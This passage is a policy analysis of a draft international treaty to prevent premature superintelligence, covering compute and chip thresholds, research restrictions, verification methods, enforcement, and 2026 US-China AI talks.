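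### Would a national law help foreign rivals?

A strict law might push developers abroad, but the largest training runs would be hard to move. Most AI chips are in American data centres, as Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026), and Washington can use export controls to stop a developer from rebuilding elsewhere. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Research that needs only a few chips could still move easily.

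A more serious worry is that Chinese developers are already close behind. Sputnik cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. In late 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused, it would probably take a couple of years for someone else to catch up.

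Some evidence suggests that an American pause would help China less. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China is probably many years behind in making AI chips. The gap between models could still be small, because methods and data also matter. Amodei accuses Chinese developers of distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. If they rely on it heavily, an American pause would slow them too. The six months are also only the time China would need to reach the current American level, and nobody knows how much longer superintelligence would take.

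The objection therefore seems right about a long American pause but weak against laws like SB 53, which delay developers very little. Some Chinese commentators have the same suspicion about American companies. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". This is the two-firm game with countries as the players, except that no government above them can impose the penalty.

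### Limits on training and chips

A treaty could bind both countries, and Yudkowsky is among those who want one. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written a full draft. Each member country would have to prevent anyone in its territory from developing superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. As with the takeover test in the Sanders-Casar bill, nobody could easily prove that a system meets this definition. The draft avoids the problem by presuming that anyone who trains a model above the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to create a superintelligence.

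The limits are much lower than those in American law. The costs below assume $2 an hour for each H100 chip, as before.

| Training run | Rule | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring | Up to $14,000 |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | The developer reports its code and data beforehand, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site | $14,000 to $1.4 million |
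| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, apart from exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars | More than $1.4 million |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10^23 | Prohibited | More than $140,000 |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations, would have been illegal. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 limit, and people could keep using them. The independent researcher in the earlier example, who fine-tunes a large model with 10^20 operations, would not need approval unless the treaty banned her method.

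Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They set the limits low partly because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous.

A government can't enforce a training limit on chips it doesn't know about, so the treaty would require each country to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in facilities declared to an international technical body within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. On optimistic assumptions about their speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an illegal run on an undeclared cluster would be impractically slow. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres would stay where they are. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely.

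Inspectors would then use cameras and measurements of electricity use to check what the chips are doing. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. A data centre with slow cables could therefore run an existing chatbot but not train a new one. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

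A data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their limit of 16 is thus well below what they think governments can reliably detect. New chips are easier to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips and ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty, which would give those countries a reason to join.

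### Why a limit on computing weakens

Assume that better training methods cut the number of operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After *t* years, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take

10^25 ÷ 3^*t*

operations. After two years that is about 1.1 × 10^24, and roughly a month later the run would fall below the draft's prohibition, though it would still need approval.

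The rate is an assumption, and Barnett cites estimates ranging from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. At the fastest rate, the same model would take about 2.8 × 10^21 operations after two years. Sixteen H100s could do that in about two days without needing anyone's approval.

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. At the threefold rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 5 after one year and fewer than 2 after two. After three years, governments would have to monitor single chips, and eventually people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

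Progress can also come in jumps. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold on its own. The treaty's members might get little warning of another such discovery.

These rates come from years when researchers worked freely and had more computing power each year. A cap on training would probably lower them, because some of the most important improvements help only in large runs. But even much slower progress would eventually make a fixed limit ineffective, so the draft also restricts research.

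### What researchers could no longer do

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- methods for spreading training across many sites, or for avoiding the thresholds;
- advances in manufacturing chips relevant to AI;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The draft leaves a Research Controls division to decide which of this work is prohibited and which is controlled. The division sits within the technical body, where every member country has a representative. Scientists could continue controlled research under their government's supervision. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

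The same division could later move the line, including at a researcher's request. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the line immediately for 30 days. After that, the change would need approval from an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, and either could veto it. Two foreign governments might therefore close a field to scientists in Canada or India, or keep it closed.

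Suppose a Canadian professor discovers a way to train general language models with half the computation, and the division has prohibited such work. Canada would have to stop her from developing the method, publishing it, teaching it or supervising a student who works on it. Her university could not fund or host the project, and she could not help a colleague abroad with it. Moving to another member country would not make the work legal. A researcher who made such a discovery by accident would report it through a secure channel.

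Each member would have to pass laws with penalties strong enough to deter researchers, but the draft does not specify sentences. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

The bans on publishing and teaching would be the hardest part for the United States to carry out. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a plurality of the Supreme Court reasoned that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. Signing the treaty would therefore not remove the First Amendment problem that Mark and Scher see in mandatory research secrecy.

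### How to detect forbidden research

Scher examines this problem in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which lists 28 methods. He cites a finding that about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. The draft treaty allows unmonitored clusters twice that size, so a small team could develop a forbidden method on legal hardware.

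Using the method would be harder. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the team would have to test the method on more chips. Scher therefore sees value in inspecting the training code on monitored clusters for techniques that were unknown before the treaty. Inspections can't reveal what a country does in a secret data centre, but they would keep new methods out of the largest known data centres.

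| Method | Scher's assessment | Cost to privacy or free inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Among the best ways to find secret projects, and simple to set up | Small |
| Intelligence gathering | Also among the best, although AI research leaves fewer physical traces than a weapons programme | Governments spy on researchers and people close to them |
| Automated review of code at declared organisations | Among the best for known developers, if inspectors can be sure that the software sees all the code and nobody can fool it | Moderate, if inspectors see only what the software flags |
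| Scanning what people ask AI models and what the models answer | Also among the best, but users can disguise their work and hidden chips escape it | Software reads everybody's conversations |
| Signed statements from several employees | Cheap, but ineffective against a highly competent adversary | Small |
| Lie detectors | Scientists have not established that they work as a screening tool, though a weak signal might prompt an investigation | Intrusive questioning of people whom nobody suspects |
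| Tests for unexplained gains in ability | Cannot prove a violation and cannot cover a secret model | Small |

Some of the other methods would change how researchers live and work. Officials could put monitoring software on their work computers, make them leave their phones outside, and read their papers before publication, and American and Chinese officials could interview them. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. An official who reads papers in advance could also delay one that embarrasses the government. Whistleblower programmes carry much less of this risk. The draft strengthens them by voiding contracts that forbid reporting and offering asylum to informants and their families.

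Fairly few people would need to be watched, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands. Most of them would presumably obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but he calls the figure speculative.

He considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Under the draft, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a request from the Executive Council. But the Council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. This seems to be a mistake, and the easiest fix would be to exclude the inspected country from the vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a country no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, although no member has ever requested one. Refusing an inspection under the AI treaty would at least arouse suspicion,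 and the draft expressly allows both countries to keep spying on each other.

### Why waiting might remove the option

Barnett, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments should protect their ability to stop AI development even if they don't want to use it yet. He sorts the possible obstacles by how hard they would be to undo. A government that refuses foreign inspections can allow them later. Chips that have spread across many countries are difficult to recover. It is almost impossible to make researchers forget a better training method, or to get rid of a dangerous model once somebody has trained it.

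A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer that deleted a dangerous model would have no way to prove to another country that it had destroyed every copy. A treaty signed after a dangerous model had been trained would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it.

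That problem may arise before any treaty takes effect. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they saw no clear sign that existing models could do much to advance the development of superintelligence, so they let companies keep running them. This was the draft's main concession to industry. As of 2026, Scher expects that AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. People could then carry on the forbidden research with the old models they are still allowed to run. The draft needs a stricter rule for models that can do such work.

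Barnett recommends steps that governments could take now without stopping research. They could find existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few countries and fund better monitoring technology.

He argues for acting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. That is a decent reason for measures that impose little burden, but a poor one for more burdensome measures, since people could say the same about many technologies. Some of his steps would have drawbacks. Pushing small buyers towards renting would help the largest cloud companies, and many countries would dislike depending on foreign data centres.

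### Enforcement, power and lost benefits

Under Article XII of the draft, a member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its equipment by military force. These actions would normally be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, and the member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop.

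Evidence of a violation might be wrong. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, and forbidden AI research would be harder to identify. A threat of force might deter a small country, but the United States and China could not easily make such a threat credible to each other, because using force would risk a nuclear war.

The draft is partly modelled on the nuclear treaty, which slowed the spread of weapons but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from acquiring them. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built outside the agreement to be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. If so, a treaty that worked as well as the nuclear one would gain time without ensuring safety. That time would still be valuable if researchers used it to learn how to control a superintelligence.

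Critics also fear that the agreement would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse central control of chips and lists of researchers. They reply that the present race is worse, because a superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. But this reply applies only if somebody can control a superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues doubt. Their better answer is that extinction would be worse than surveillance. People who think extinction very unlikely will not be persuaded, and they have good reason to worry about a council of two governments that no court can overrule. The draft lets the council admit other countries, which would spread the power but make agreement slower.

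The agreement would also delay useful technology, possibly for decades. People would keep today's models, and the exemptions might allow new ones for medicine, but a better general-purpose model might find treatments that a specialised one would miss. Restrictions could end once researchers had a record of solving control problems over several years and experts broadly agreed that the solutions worked. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, but are not confident it would be long enough.

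Supporters of the treaty argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify its harms, such as lost medicines and surveillance. That seems right if the figure is roughly correct and the treaty would remove much of the risk. If the chance is one in a million, the treaty would probably do more harm than it prevented.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

By mid-September 2026, fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"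 dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Bessent said in November that the purpose of the US-China AI dialogue was for the two countries to warn each other promptly about serious AI incidents and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

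Trump then said both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Around the same time, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. Neither government has announced a limit on training or research.

The talks still resemble the first stage that Scher and colleagues propose, in which countries build confidence and share information before they accept any limits. A warning channel would be useful even if no further agreement followed, but it would rely on each government to report its own accidents.

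In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions until China agrees to a mutual slowdown. In the earlier game, suppose China values a race at 3 and a joint pause that keeps it second at 2. A threat to lower China's payoff from racing by more than 1 would make the pause its better choice.

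The threat of trade restrictions works only if China believes it. The restrictions would hurt Americans too, and China can retaliate, as it did in 2025 by limiting rare earth exports. Pressure would also strengthen Chinese commentators' suspicion that talk of a slowdown is meant to hold China back. The United States could reduce that suspicion by promising to relax its chip controls in return for a verified pause. The Straits Times reported that Bessent has instead called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models and said he expected the limits on chips and remote access to stay.
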